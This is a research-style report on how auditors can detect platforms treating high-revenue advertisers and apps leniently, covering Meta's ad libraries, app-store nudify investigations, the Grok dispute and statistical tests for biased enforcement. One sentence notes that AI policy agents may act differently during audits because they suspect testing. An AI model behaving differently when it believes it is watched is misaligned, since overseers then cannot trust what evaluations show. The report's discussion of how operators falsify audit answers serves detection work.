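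### How little an operator has to change

Researchers call this kind of behaviour audit manipulation. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a platform changing its answers to a regulator to pass an audit, without changing its answers to other users. Meta's deletions in Japan were real, so they don't fit the definition exactly, but in both cases an operator that can predict an auditor's queries can behave well on those and leave everything else as it was.

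Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, use the Japanese case as their main example and calculate how much an operator would have to change. Their formula applies to any comparison between two groups. An auditor of revenue-tracking leniency might ask an operator to run its classifier on 400 confirmed violations, 200 from large advertisers and 200 from small ones, and allow a gap of up to 5 percentage points between the miss rates. The minimum number of answers that the operator must falsify is

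(true gap − allowed gap) × number of cases in the smaller group.

If the true gap is 6 points, the operator can pass by changing two answers (0.01 × 200). A gap of 15 points requires changing only 20.

The auditor can include some cases whose true outcome it already knows, perhaps because it watched those ads on the platform. If the operator falsifies one of these, the auditor will notice. But if the auditor knows the outcomes of 20 cases out of 400 and the operator falsifies two of the 400, the chance of catching the operator is only about 10%.

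The known cases must also stay secret, because an operator can prepare for a public set of test ads. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved that an operator that knows what the auditor expects can always find answers that look both fair and honest, if such answers exist.

Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the audit inside a larger set of cases. The operator must first record its answers to the whole set. The auditor then looks up a random selection, using a cryptographic method that hides from the operator which answers are read. To be confident of passing, the operator has to falsify answers throughout the set, and falsify more of them than its true gap would require, because an unlucky selection could still expose it. In tests with data on credit, criminal records and hate speech, this often roughly doubled the chance of detecting the manipulation.

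The chance stayed very small for hate speech, where one of the groups made up only 8% of the cases. Large advertisers are rare too, so an auditor should include more of them than a random sample would. The method also needs an honest auditor. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers a platform that colludes with its auditor, and warns that cryptographic proofs of fairness do not show that an auditor's inputs reflect the model's real answers.

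A policy agent might behave differently in an audit even without instructions from the operator, because recent models often suspect that they are being tested.

### Checks the operator can't prepare for

An auditor of an ad library can hide its intentions with less effort. It could secretly prepare 200 scam-related search terms, choose 100 at random to search every day for a month, and leave the rest until the last day. Because the split is random, both groups should return about the same number of scam ads on that day. If the terms searched daily return far fewer, the searches must have changed enforcement, and the results for the unused terms represent the platform more accurately. The auditor should judge only ads whose content breaks a rule, because Meta might also remove borderline ads when it rechecks them.

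Le Pochat and colleagues avoided keywords by following whole pages. This method still relies on the operator to show every ad. They had no reason to think Facebook was withholding any, but they couldn't confirm that it wasn't.

To detect whether an operator has distorted its ad library, an auditor needs evidence from outside the library. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, published in 2023, argues that manipulation is undetectable without a second source that the platform can't tamper with. If the auditor can match records in the two sources exactly, a single contradiction is enough to expose the manipulation.

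Volunteers who donate the ads they see can provide such a source. *Facebook Ads Monitor* (2020) describes a system that gathered ads from users in Brazil. Le Pochat and colleagues report that the system collected 38,110 ads during the 2018 elections and identified 835 political ones (2.2%) that neither the advertiser nor Facebook had labelled.

Donated ads can also show how much a library search misses. If volunteers donate 500 scam ads that should be in the library and the auditor's search finds 300 of them, the search probably finds about 60% of all scam ads. If the search returned 6,000 scam ads, the total would then be roughly 10,000. This estimate is probably too low, because widely shown ads are more likely to turn up in both the search and the donations.

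The volunteers may not be typical either. According to documents Horwitz reported, people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, because Meta's software tries to match ads to their interests. A panel of careful, technically minded volunteers could miss much of the fraud that reaches the people most at risk.

Fraud reports to banks and the police are another source that an operator can't delete. A British regulator found that Meta's products were involved in 54% of payment-related scam losses in 2023, more than double the share of all other social platforms combined. Singapore police reported in February 2024 that over 90% of the country's social media fraud victims had encountered the scam on Facebook or Instagram. If scam ads disappear from a library but losses traced to the platform don't fall, the auditor has reason to suspect a clean-up like the one in Japan.

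The comparison is loose because victims report late or not at all, and the losses come from scams in private messages and free listings as well as ads. A bank also may not know which account bought the ad its customer saw, so its records can cast doubt on a library but can't show whether the operator treated large advertisers more leniently.

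## What the evidence from app stores shows

Auditors can learn a little more about revenue from app stores than from ad libraries, which don't show what most advertisers pay. Outside firms estimate how much people spend in each app, and the store's commission is a share of that spending, so an auditor can roughly estimate what a store would lose by removing an app. But no published study appears to compare how often stores remove violating apps that earn them different amounts of commission. The evidence so far shows that stores miss violations, earn money from some of them and give large developers special terms.

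### How stores review apps and earn from them

Developers must submit every app and update to Apple before it can appear in the App Store. *Rule 52 Order After Trial on the Merits* (2021), in which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided Epic Games's antitrust suit against Apple, describes the process. Software scans each app for malware, and a human reviewer checks that the app matches its description and doesn't ask for access it has no use for, such as a tic-tac-toe game that wants the camera. Apple had about 500 reviewers at the time. Some apps behaved well during review and changed afterwards. Apple's former head of app review put the error rate at around 15% in 2015, but that rate can include good apps rejected as well as bad apps approved, so it doesn't show how often reviewers missed bad apps.

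Senior executives can overrule the reviewers. In a pre-trial filing that argues its own side, Epic Games (2021) described an Executive Review Board that sets App Store policy and decides exceptions to the guidelines. Its members have included Matt Fischer, the vice president in charge of the App Store. An auditor who tests only routine review could miss leniency in the board's decisions.

According to the same filing, Apple takes 30% of what customers pay for apps and for digital purchases inside them, or 15% for subscriptions after the first year. Google also takes up to 30%, and both companies sell ads in their stores' search results. Apple doesn't require its payment system for physical goods or services such as Uber rides, so some very popular apps pay it almost nothing. At the time of the trial, games brought in about 70% of App Store revenue, from fewer than 10% of its customers.

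A store has reason to protect a popular app that pays commission, both because of the revenue and because a mistaken removal would affect many users. But popularity also brings complaints and press attention. In January 2016 a fake Minecraft sequel, priced at $6.99, reached the top five of the US paid chart. Apple removed it after the press noticed. Its 30% commission was about $2.10 a sale, which was small compared with the embarrassment. Three months later another fake was second in the UK's paid iPad chart.

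Apple also has a commercial reason to be strict. In its own surveys, at least half of users in most countries called security and privacy important to their choice of an iPhone, so a scandal over one app could cost Apple more than the app's commission. Apple may also lose little commission by enforcing its rules if users move to a similar app that pays the same rate. Data are therefore needed to determine whether popular apps get more protection or more scrutiny.

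### Two investigations of nudify apps

In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group that later counted child abuse ads on Meta's platforms, published *Broken Promises*, an investigation of apps that can make people in photos appear undressed. The group searched Google Play and Apple's App Store for words such as "nudify", added apps from a list supplied by CNBC, and tested them on AI-generated pictures of fictional women. It found 55 such apps on Google Play and 47 in the App Store. Because 38 were in both, the total was 64 different apps.

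AppMagic, an analytics firm, estimated that people had downloaded the apps more than 705 million times and spent $117 million in them. If the two stores took their full 30% cut, their combined share would be about $35 million over the apps' lifetimes. Much of that probably came from harmless uses, because many of the apps are general tools for making videos or swapping faces. That is little money for Apple or Google, so it is a weak motive for tolerating a scandal. But a weak motive can be enough if a store puts a low value on stopping violations.

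Both companies asked the group for its list but declined to give it a comment. Apple told CNBC that it had removed 28 of the apps and warned other developers to fix theirs or risk removal. The group counted 27 removals, or 57% of the apps it had found in Apple's store. Google said it had suspended several apps and was still reviewing. Within hours it had removed 31, or 56% of the apps the group had found in Google's store.

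Tech Transparency Project's second investigation, *Dangerous by Design*, followed in April and looked at how people find these apps. Using new accounts, testers typed seven search terms into each store and tried the top ten results. Apple's store returned 46 different apps, 18 of which could undress women or show them scantily clad. Google Play returned 49, and 20 of them could do the same.

The stores also promoted some of these apps. An ad for a nudify app was the top result in three of the Apple searches, and Google showed a carousel of ads that included openly pornographic apps. A store earns money from such ads before anyone pays for a subscription. Apple's autocomplete suggestions led testers to nine more nudify apps, and Google's led them to two.

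AppMagic put the April apps' downloads at 483 million and their lifetime revenue at more than $122 million. These totals can't be added to January's, because some apps appear in both. Apple declined to comment but removed 15 apps after the group and Bloomberg News shared the findings. Google removed seven. Its spokesman, Dan Jackson, said that many of the apps had been suspended and that Google investigates when people report violations. Neither company answered a question about what it does with revenue from apps that break its rules.

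The group suggested that this revenue "may be why" the companies had been less than vigilant. The investigations establish a financial interest, and they are good evidence of under-enforcement, since anyone could find these apps by searching for "nudify". But they didn't compare the removal rates of large and small earners, even though January's list included some small ones, such as WonderSnap, which earned an estimated $50,000. If the stores also overlook nudify apps that earn nothing, revenue is a poor explanation for the under-enforcement.

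An app that stayed in the store had not necessarily escaped enforcement. Two apps from the January report, DreamFace and RemakeFace, were still on Google Play in April but would no longer produce nudes. They would still put a woman in a bikini, which the group considered a violation. The developer of Kindroid, another app, disagreed, saying that "swimwear is not sexual content under any standard definition". A lawyer for Reface said Google had investigated that app after the January report and found it fully compliant. An auditor who counts every remaining app as a missed violation would therefore include some apps that had been fixed and some whose violations were disputed.

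### Special terms for large developers

The Epic trial produced better evidence of favouritism, but of a different kind. Fortune (2021) described a 2018 slide deck showing that Apple let Netflix use software tools closed to other developers and approve Apple's promotional stories about Netflix. Emails published a year earlier showed that Apple had agreed to take 15% of Amazon's video subscription revenue from the first day, when other developers paid 30% for the first year (9to5Mac, 2020).

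None of these commercial favours shows Apple overlooking a dangerous or abusive app. The U.S. District Court considered whether Apple misused app review, but the accusation was that Apple rejected rivals to its own products, and the judge called the evidence for that weak.

Large developers could also lose favours when they threatened Apple's income. According to TechSpot, Apple took away Hulu's access to a subscription management tool after Hulu used it to move subscribers from Apple's billing to its own website. When Netflix planned to stop selling subscriptions through its app, Apple offered favours and then considered "punitive" measures. Fortnite had earned Apple large commissions, but Apple removed it from the App Store after Epic broke the payment terms of its contract.

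A store loses almost no money by removing an app that avoids commission, and may even protect its revenue, because the removal deters other developers from avoiding commission. A store driven by revenue would therefore be strict about payment violations and lenient about other violations by apps that pay commission. If an auditor counted both kinds of violation together, the strictness could cancel out the leniency, so a study of removals should leave payment violations out.

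### The dispute over X and Grok

In January 2026, users of the social network X were using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to create sexualised images of real women and children. Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps* (2026) reports about three million such images in 11 days. Three senators asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps until Musk dealt with the problem (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*). Both apps were still available in the two companies' stores near the end of the month.

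Critics suspected that the stores were going easy on a rich company with a huge audience. The same suspicion had come up before over Meta's apps, according to heise online's *Grok allegedly close to App Store expulsion*. Apple's answer became public only in April, when NBC News obtained a letter Apple had sent to the senators. According to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*, Apple had rejected xAI's first fix and privately warned that it would remove Grok unless xAI made further changes. It approved a second version. When the Tech Transparency Project tested the Grok app for its April report, the app refused to undress women, but another company's app that used Grok to generate images still did.

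The letter shows that Apple enforced its rules against Grok, but the app stayed available while xAI worked on the fix. That could be favouritism or Apple's usual practice, since Apple also gave some small developers a warning and a chance to repair their apps. To tell which, an auditor would need to know whether the developers of the 28 apps that Apple removed had the same chance first. Even then, the auditor couldn't use one famous app to separate the effect of commission from the effects of the number of users, the threat of a public fight with Musk or the attention of three senators.

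### What removal statistics leave out

The largest study of removals is several years old and measures popularity rather than revenue. *Demystifying Removed Apps in iOS App Store* (Lin, 2021) compared daily snapshots of Apple's store from January 2019 to April 2020 and identified 1,033,488 apps that had disappeared at least once. About 5% of them (51,704) had ever ranked among the top 1,500 in their category. Most of the rest were neglected, and 85% of all removed apps had no user ratings.

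Whether the 5% is evidence that Apple spares popular apps depends on what share of all apps were popular. With 25 categories, the rankings had room for about 37,500 apps at a time, or 2% of the 1.8 million in the store. The share that had ever ranked was higher, by an unknown amount. If it was below 5%, popular apps were more likely than others to disappear, and if it was above 5%, they were less likely.

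Lin also couldn't tell whether Apple or the developer had withdrawn an app. Some apps' popularity was fake. Lin examined 854 apps that had been in their category's top ten shortly before removal and could suggest a reason for the removal of 722. About two-thirds of those 722 showed signs of manipulated rankings, such as duplicated reviews.

Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* gives totals for app removals by reason, category and country. Apple reviewed 9.1 million submissions in 2025 and rejected 2.1 million. It removed 166,899 apps from a store of about 2.2 million. Fraud and a design category that Apple describes as a clean-up of outdated apps account for 98% of the removals for which it lists leading causes. Only 360 removals were for sexual and pornographic content. Developers appealed 26,305 removals and won 423, or 1.6%. Apple says the rate is low because most of the appealed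 apps were illegal or fraudulent.

The report doesn't give the commission that removed apps had paid, their downloads, or the time between a first complaint and removal. It also doesn't count warnings or violating apps that stayed up. The closest it comes to a revenue breakdown is a list of removals by category, in which games make up 18%. That share can't show whether Apple favours games, its most lucrative category, because the report doesn't give the number of games in the store or the number that broke the rules.

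### A matched study of removals

A better study would compare pairs of apps that have the same violation and similar age, category and downloads, but earn the store very different commissions. The auditor would report them on the same day and record how long each stayed up. AppMagic's estimates for some of the January apps suggest that such pairs exist.

| App | Downloads | Revenue | Revenue per 1,000 downloads |
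|---|---|---|---|
| DreamFace | Over 10 million | $1 million | About $100 |
| AI Dress Up | Over 10 million | Over $100,000 | About $10 |
| Swapify | Over 500,000 | Over $100,000 | About $200 |
| WonderSnap | Over 500,000 | $50,000 | About $100 |

DreamFace and AI Dress Up had similar numbers of downloads, but DreamFace had earned roughly ten times as much. Matching apps on downloads should keep the number of complaints from other users roughly equal within each pair. As with ad libraries, the auditor should measure downloads and revenue over the 90 days before the report date, because lifetime totals like those in the table grow the longer an app stays in the store.

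The auditor could start with face-swapping apps to find enough violators. Indicator reports that researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 of them by hand and found that 109 could make nude images of people without their consent. Every app in the audit should fail the same test, with the same photo and the same request, so that no app's violation is worse or more doubtful than that of the app it is paired with.

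The auditor would then send each report through the store's ordinary complaint form, in random order, with the same wording and a recording of the test. Journalists should not be involved until the follow-up ends. In both 2026 investigations the removals came after news organisations had become involved, so they show how the stores respond to bad publicity rather than to ordinary complaints. The follow-up should be short, perhaps 30 days, because people could be harmed in the meantime.

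In each pair, the auditor would note which app the store removed first. If commission makes no difference, the lower-paying app should be removed first about half the time. If it is removed first 70% of the time, the study needs about 50 pairs with a clear order of removal to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 65%, it needs about 85. The 109 face-swapping apps could supply at most 54 pairs, and many of those would be lost because the apps had no good match or the store removed neither. The auditor would probably need to add apps that broke other rules, pairing each app only with others that broke the same rule.

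Removal rates can mislead when developers fix their apps before the store acts. Suppose a store removes 30 of 100 high-commission apps and 50 of 100 low-commission ones. If developers had already fixed 40 of the high-commission apps and 10 of the low-commission ones, the store removed 30 of the 60 unrepaired high-commission apps (50%) and 50 of the 90 unrepaired low-commission apps (56%). Most of the 20-point gap would then come from faster repairs by the developers of high-commission apps, who had more to lose. But the store may also have given those developers a warning and more time, which would itself be leniency. The auditor should therefore retest the apps every few days and ask developers whether and when the store contacted them. Their answers would also help to identify apps that developers withdrew themselves. The auditor should keep checking after a removal too, because about a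 third of the apps in Lin's study came back.

Outsiders would have to estimate the commission each app pays, because the rate can be 15% or 30% and some developers have private terms. They also can't see what an app spends on search ads. Random errors in the estimates would tend to make a real effect look smaller, so a finding of no difference in enforcement would be weaker evidence than a clear gap.

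If the high-commission apps did last longer, the reason could still be caution. Two apps with equal downloads can have very different numbers of paying subscribers, who would lose something they had bought if the store removed the app by mistake. A recording that proves the violation makes fear of such a mistake less reasonable but doesn't remove it. The auditor could compare apps with similar numbers of subscribers, some of which bill through the store while others bill through their own websites and pay the store little or nothing. The auditor could also compare the same app before and after a change in commission rules.

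## Comparing enforcement across revenue levels

Outsiders can only estimate how much revenue an operator earns from an app or advertiser. The operator has the exact figures, so an auditor with access to its records could compare enforcement at every level of revenue. The easiest comparison is the share of each revenue group's ads that the operator removes, but that share depends on how often advertisers in the group break the rules as well as how leniently the operator treats them.

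### Why removal rates mislead

An operator can remove small advertisers' ads at four times the rate of large advertisers' ads and still miss the same share of violations in both groups. Suppose 2% of small advertisers' ads and 0.5% of large advertisers' ads break the rules. If the operator removes 1.6% of the small advertisers' ads and 0.4% of the large advertisers' ads, and every removal is correct, it misses 20% of violations in each group. Equal removal rates can also hide leniency toward large advertisers. If 2% of small advertisers' ads and 3.2% of large advertisers' ads break the rules, and the operator correctly removes 1.6% of each group's ads, it misses 20% of violations by small advertisers and 50% of those by large ones.

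A similar problem arose in a dispute over political bias on Twitter. *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studied 9,000 politically active users during the 2020 US presidential election. People who used Trump hashtags shared four times as many links to low-quality news sites as people who used Biden hashtags, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *social media users actions rather than biased policies could drive differences*. That was true even when politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the sites. Techdirt's *Researchers Confirm* quotes the paper's calculation that under a neutral rule, with a 1% chance of suspension for each such link, Twitter would suspend 2.41 times as many Trump supporters as Biden supporters.

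Reviewing individual decisions can correct a misleading enforcement rate, but only if the reviewer checks enough of them. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) found that moderators removed a larger share of the content posted from throwaway accounts than from other accounts. One of the researchers then reviewed 48 removed and 48 unremoved items from each kind of account, and the study concluded that moderators treated both kinds the same. With samples that small, a reviewer would usually miss a difference between error rates of 10% and 20%.

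The auditor also has to compare violations of the same type. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* labelled a sample of tweets and checked five months later which ones were gone. Twitter had removed scams and adult content more often than hate speech, so a group that mostly posted hate speech would have seemed to be treated leniently.

### The outcome test and how it fails

The economist Gary Becker proposed looking at the results of decisions instead of how often people make them. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) explains his argument with bank loans. If a bank applies one standard to everybody, minority borrowers who get loans should repay them as often as white borrowers do. If they repay more often, the bank has probably lent only to exceptionally reliable minority applicants. Researchers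 call this comparison an outcome test and have often used it to study police searches.

In ad enforcement, the auditor would compare the share of punished accounts that prove guilty among large and small accounts. If the share is higher among large accounts, the operator may have demanded more certainty before punishing them. Two hypothetical cases show how this reasoning can fail.

| Operator's threshold | Risk of small accounts | Risk of large accounts | Punished small accounts that are guilty | Punished large accounts that are guilty |
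|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for everyone | 0.1 or 0.6 | 0.1 or 0.9 | 60% | 90% |
| 0.5 for small accounts, 0.8 for large | 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.7 or 0.9 | 90% | 90% |

The large accounts that the operator with one threshold punishes are more obviously guilty than the small ones, which produces a gap of 30 points that can be mistaken for leniency towards large accounts. The operator with two thresholds is lenient towards large accounts but produces no gap. It spares large accounts with a risk of 0.7, which it would punish if they were small, but the comparison includes only punished accounts. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) likewise warns that an outcome test can fail to detect discrimination.

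Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality. The outcome test averages over everyone the operator punished, but only the cases closest to the threshold show where it is. *Discrimination Against Immigrants in the Criminal Justice System* (2022) therefore compares only defendants whom judges came close to detaining before trial. Estimating which defendants those were required three further assumptions. An auditor with the operator's risk scores wouldn't need to make such an estimate, because the scores show where the operator begins to act.

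Outcome tests are also harder to apply to ad enforcement than to police searches, because a search either finds something or doesn't, while punishing an account doesn't reveal whether it was guilty. Counting successful appeals as the operator's errors can mislead, because large accounts have staff to handle appeals. Suppose the operator wrongly punishes 100 of every 1,000 accounts it acts against, whatever their size. If 80 of the 100 large accounts appeal and win, but only 20 of the 100 small ones do, the operator's decisions look 92% correct for large accounts and 98% correct for small ones. An outcome test would then wrongly suggest that the operator favours small accounts.

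*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, treats successful appeals as a minimum count of wrongful removals. For example, an operator that removes a million items and reverses 47,000 on appeal has missed a target of 3% errors, regardless of how many people never appealed. Some reversals may not correct real mistakes, but the operator would still have missed the target unless that were true of more than a third of them. Comparing these minimums for two groups can't show which group suffered more errors, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that the counts cannot test for discrimination.

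### Estimating thresholds from totals

Simoiu and colleagues designed a threshold test that estimates thresholds without individual risk scores, and applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina. In their model, an officer estimates the probability that a driver is carrying contraband and searches the car if that probability exceeds a threshold. The threshold can vary with the driver's race and the department, as can the centre and spread of the distribution of drivers' probabilities. The researchers then found the thresholds and distributions that best reproduced the actual search rates and hit rates (the share of searches that found contraband).

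The police searched 5.4% of Black drivers and 3.1% of white drivers, with hit rates of 29% and 32%. The model estimated search thresholds of 7% for Black drivers and 15% for white drivers. In Raleigh, the outcome test suggested bias against white drivers, because searches of Black drivers succeeded more often (16% against 13%). The model contradicted this result, estimating thresholds of 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers. As a check, Simoiu and colleagues replaced race with the day of the week and correctly found little difference.

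An auditor of ads could replace race with revenue level, departments with countries and searches with removals, but would need more than two revenue levels. For each revenue level in each country, the auditor would have two observations, the removal rate and the hit rate, and three unknowns, the threshold and the centre and spread of the curve. Simoiu and colleagues reduced the unknowns by assuming that race and department affect the curve independently. Under the same assumption, an auditor with three revenue levels would need at least five countries to have more observations than unknowns. With two revenue levels, there would always be two more unknowns than observations, however many countries the auditor added. The assumption may also be wrong for ads, since large advertisers could be riskier than small ones in one country and safer in another.

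*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018), co-written by two of the test's inventors, points out that the test's results depend partly on the form of the model and on starting assumptions, and that few practitioners have the training to use it properly. Two hypothetical situations in the original paper illustrate the problem. In both, the police search 71% of one group and 64% of another, with hit rates of 39% and 44%. The thresholds are 30% and 35% in one situation and 30% and 25% in the other, which changes which group is treated more strictly.

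Running the test separately on different periods can also distort the estimated risk curves. Yuan and Ye (2026), in *The Cross-Context Threshold Test*, found that the curves differed greatly between daylight and darkness, even though the people on the street around sunset should be much the same. Their version uses one curve for both and requires the threshold in darkness to be no higher than in daylight. In simulations, it recovered more of the true bias but estimated the thresholds less accurately. An auditor could use a single curve to compare enforcement in two periods, but fixing in advance which way the threshold changes would partly assume the answer.

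*A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024) offers a simpler method. In ad enforcement, it would find leniency towards large accounts only if the operator punished them less often and the ones it punished turned out to be guilty more often. Under one assumption about the two groups' risks, roughly that guilt is about equally hard to judge in both, this combination proves that the thresholds for punishment differ. Gaebler and Goel applied the method to 2.8 million police stops by 56 agencies in California and found evidence of discrimination against Black people at 33 agencies and against Hispanic people at 32. The ordinary outcome test suggested that about a third of the agencies were biased against white people compared with Black people, which conflicts with most earlier research.

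The assumption is less safe for advertisers, because an operator often knows much more about its large accounts. Suppose half of small accounts have a risk of 0.6, 30% of large accounts have a risk of 0.9, and all other accounts have a risk of 0.1. An operator with a single threshold of 0.5 punishes 50% of small accounts and 30% of large ones, with hit rates of 60% and 90%. The combined test would wrongly find leniency. It can also miss real leniency. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), which applies the method to peer review, cautions that an inconclusive result is not evidence of equal thresholds.

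### Relabelling punished and unpunished cases

Internal records allow a stronger design called blind relabelling. The auditor samples ads, including those the operator approved, because the missed violations are among them. Each case needs a copy of the landing page saved on the day of the decision, because a scammer may have replaced the page since. Reviewers then judge every ad against the rule that applied at the time, without seeing the account's identity, its revenue or the operator's decision.

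Medical trials provide some evidence that blinding matters. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* compares trials whose assessors knew which patients had received the treatment with trials whose assessors didn't. For subjective yes-or-no outcomes, the odds ratios in unblinded trials were 0.64 times those in blinded trials, so a treatment that cut the odds of a bad outcome by 20% in a blinded trial would appear to cut them by 49% in an unblinded one. This estimate comes from a single analysis and is uncertain (0.43 to 0.96), and blinding had no effect when researchers pooled subjective and objective outcomes. *The impact of blinding on trial results* also concludes, with moderate certainty, that unblinded assessors probably overstate benefits. Whether an ad is misleading is often a subjective judgement too, and a reviewer who knew that the operator had approved a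 famous company's ad might be too ready to agree.

Perfect blinding is impossible when the ad names the company. The auditor can cover names and logos if the violation doesn't depend on them, and ask the reviewers to guess whether each account is large or small. If the sample is evenly split between large and small accounts and the reviewers guess right far more than half the time, the blinding has failed. The reviewers should also come from outside the operator. Agarwal and colleagues warn that when a company's software, appeals staff and auditors misread a policy in the same way, they can all miss the same errors.

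Language models could do much of the labelling. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that labels over a million items a day. Pinterest compares the system's labels with the majority vote of three people before using it to measure violations of a policy, and people continue to check a random sample afterwards.

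Even a low rate of false alarms can cause serious errors when violations are rare. Suppose the labelling model identifies every real violation but also labels 1% of innocent ads as violations, and the operator correctly leaves all innocent ads up. The table shows the result for 10,000 ads from each group.

| | Small accounts | Large accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Real violations | 200 | 100 |
| Real violations that the operator missed | 40 | 20 |
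| Innocent ads that the model calls violations | 98 | 99 |
| True miss rate | 20% | 20% |
| Apparent miss rate | 46% | 60% |

The auditor would see a 14-point gap where none exists, just because large accounts break the rules less often. To prevent this, people should check every ad the model calls a violation, about 500 of the 20,000 in this example.

### Leniency in the score or in the threshold

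If large accounts' violations are missed more often, the operator's software may be scoring them too low, or the operator may be requiring a higher score before acting against those accounts. To distinguish these causes, the auditor checks whether ads with equal scores break the rules equally often at each revenue level, and then whether action begins at the same score.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
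|---|---|---|
| Violations among small accounts' ads scored 0.40 | 40% | 40% |
| Violations among large accounts' ads scored 0.40 | 70% | 40% |
| Score at which action against small accounts begins | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Score at which action against large accounts begins | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Both operators leave up large accounts' ads that have a 70% chance of breaking a rule, but block equally risky ads from small accounts. Operator A scores large accounts' ads as less risky than they are, so an auditor who inspected only its thresholds would find nothing wrong. Operator B scores ads accurately but applies a more lenient threshold to large accounts.

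A case from American healthcare shows how money can distort a score without appearing in any rule. According to *Digital health promotion*, researchers found in 2019 that a commercial algorithm gave Black patients the same risk score as white patients who were less sick. The algorithm measured need by the cost of a patient's care, and Black patients had poorer access to care. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that the researchers studied one algorithm at one medical centre and later developed a fairer and more accurate version.

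Past enforcement decisions could mislead an ad classifier in much the same way. If 70% of a set of large advertisers' ads broke the rules but reviewers punished only 40% of the set, a classifier trained on their decisions would learn to score such ads at about 0.40. Its scores would look perfectly accurate when compared with the old decisions, and the error would show up only in a comparison with fresh labels.

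Scores can also be accurate on average and still protect a group. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) explains that a decision maker can favour a group by ignoring information that would distinguish its members. Suppose 20% of large accounts' ads have a risk of 0.90 and the rest have a risk of 0.05. An operator that ignored the difference would give them all the average score, 0.22. As predicted, 22% of them would break the rules, but an operator that blocked ads only above 0.50 would block none of them. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) compares this tactic to redlining, in which American banks judged applicants by neighbourhood alone. The 2017 paper had no evidence that any organisation had deliberately used the tactic with risk scores. An auditor can look for this tactic by building a separate classifier from all the information the operator holds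 and checking whether it finds many more violations among large accounts' low-scoring ads.

To compare thresholds, the auditor plots the share of ads that the operator acts on at each score, with a separate line for each revenue level. Human reviewers' decisions will blur the point at which action begins, but if the line for large accounts is lower at the same scores, the operator is treating equal risks differently. If the scores are biased, the auditor should first replace them with corrected estimates of risk. Jung and colleagues developed a similar comparison called risk-adjusted regression. They applied it to 2.2 million stops of pedestrians in New York and found that the police searched Black and Hispanic people more often than white people who were equally likely to have a weapon.

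That gap was larger than the one from a standard analysis that controlled for every recorded detail. Controlling for too much can hide discrimination. For example, an auditor might compare only advertisers with the same internal label, such as Meta's "High Value Account". If the label protects them, they will all receive equal treatment, and the leniency will disappear from the results. The auditor should use such details to estimate how likely an ad is to break a rule, but shouldn't treat them as legitimate reasons for sparing it.

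### Delay, strikes and appeals

An operator could treat large accounts the same as others at the first decision but favour them later. A single miss rate would hide this, so the auditor should measure the later stages separately. The rates below are invented and apply to confirmed violations.

| Stage | Small accounts | Large accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Operator removes the ad within seven days | 80% | 75% |
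| A removal leads to a strike | 90% | 70% |
| The strike survives any appeal | 95% | 85% |
| Violations that end in a lasting strike | 68% | 45% |

The removal rates differ by only 5 points, but multiplying the rates at all three stages gives a 23-point gap in lasting strikes. Large accounts would then take much longer to reach suspension.

The auditor has to measure delay separately because ads taken down after six hours and after six days both count as removed here. The auditor can compare the time from the first warning sign, such as a high risk score or a user complaint, to the removal, and the number of people who saw the ad in between. For strikes, the important accounts are those that have reached the written limit. If the operator suspends 95% of the small ones and 40% of the large ones, the difference can't come from how it counts strikes.

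The share of appeals that succeed is not enough to show whether an operator favors large advertisers, because they may appeal only when they have a strong case. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that platforms have people who don't know the outcome re-judge a sample of granted appeals. An auditor should do the same with refused appeals, then compare how often the operator wrongly granted appeals from large and small accounts. An operator can reduce its count of reversals just by granting fewer appeals, so a fall in that count doesn't mean its decisions have improved.

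Making more comparisons also raises the chance of a false alarm. With four outcomes and three types of violation, an auditor makes 12 comparisons. If they are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 46% (1 − 0.95¹²). The auditor should therefore choose the main outcome before seeing the data.

### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose the true miss rates are 20% for small accounts and 30% for large ones. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. These choices contribute the values 0.84 and 1.96 to the standard formula for the number of confirmed violations in each group:

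(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 − 0.2)² = 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01 ≈ 290.

If 2% of ads break the rules, finding 290 violations takes about 14,500 random ads from each group. If only 0.5% of large accounts' ads break the rules, the auditor needs 58,000 ads from that group. Detecting smaller gaps takes many more violations, such as about 1,090 per group to distinguish 20% from 25%. The formula assumes that violations are independent, so the auditor should take only a few ads from any one account.

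Checking the scores takes fewer cases, because violations are common among ads with middling scores. About 40 ads per group at a score of 0.40 would be enough to distinguish a 40% violation rate from a 70% one.

The auditor can save work by sampling high-scoring ads more heavily and then weighting each ad to correct for the uneven sampling. For example, 2,000 of 100,000 ads from large accounts might break the rules. The 10,000 highest-scoring ads include 1,900 of the violations, and the other 90,000 include 100. The operator misses 300 of the high-scoring violations and all 100 of the low-scoring ones, so its miss rate is 20%.

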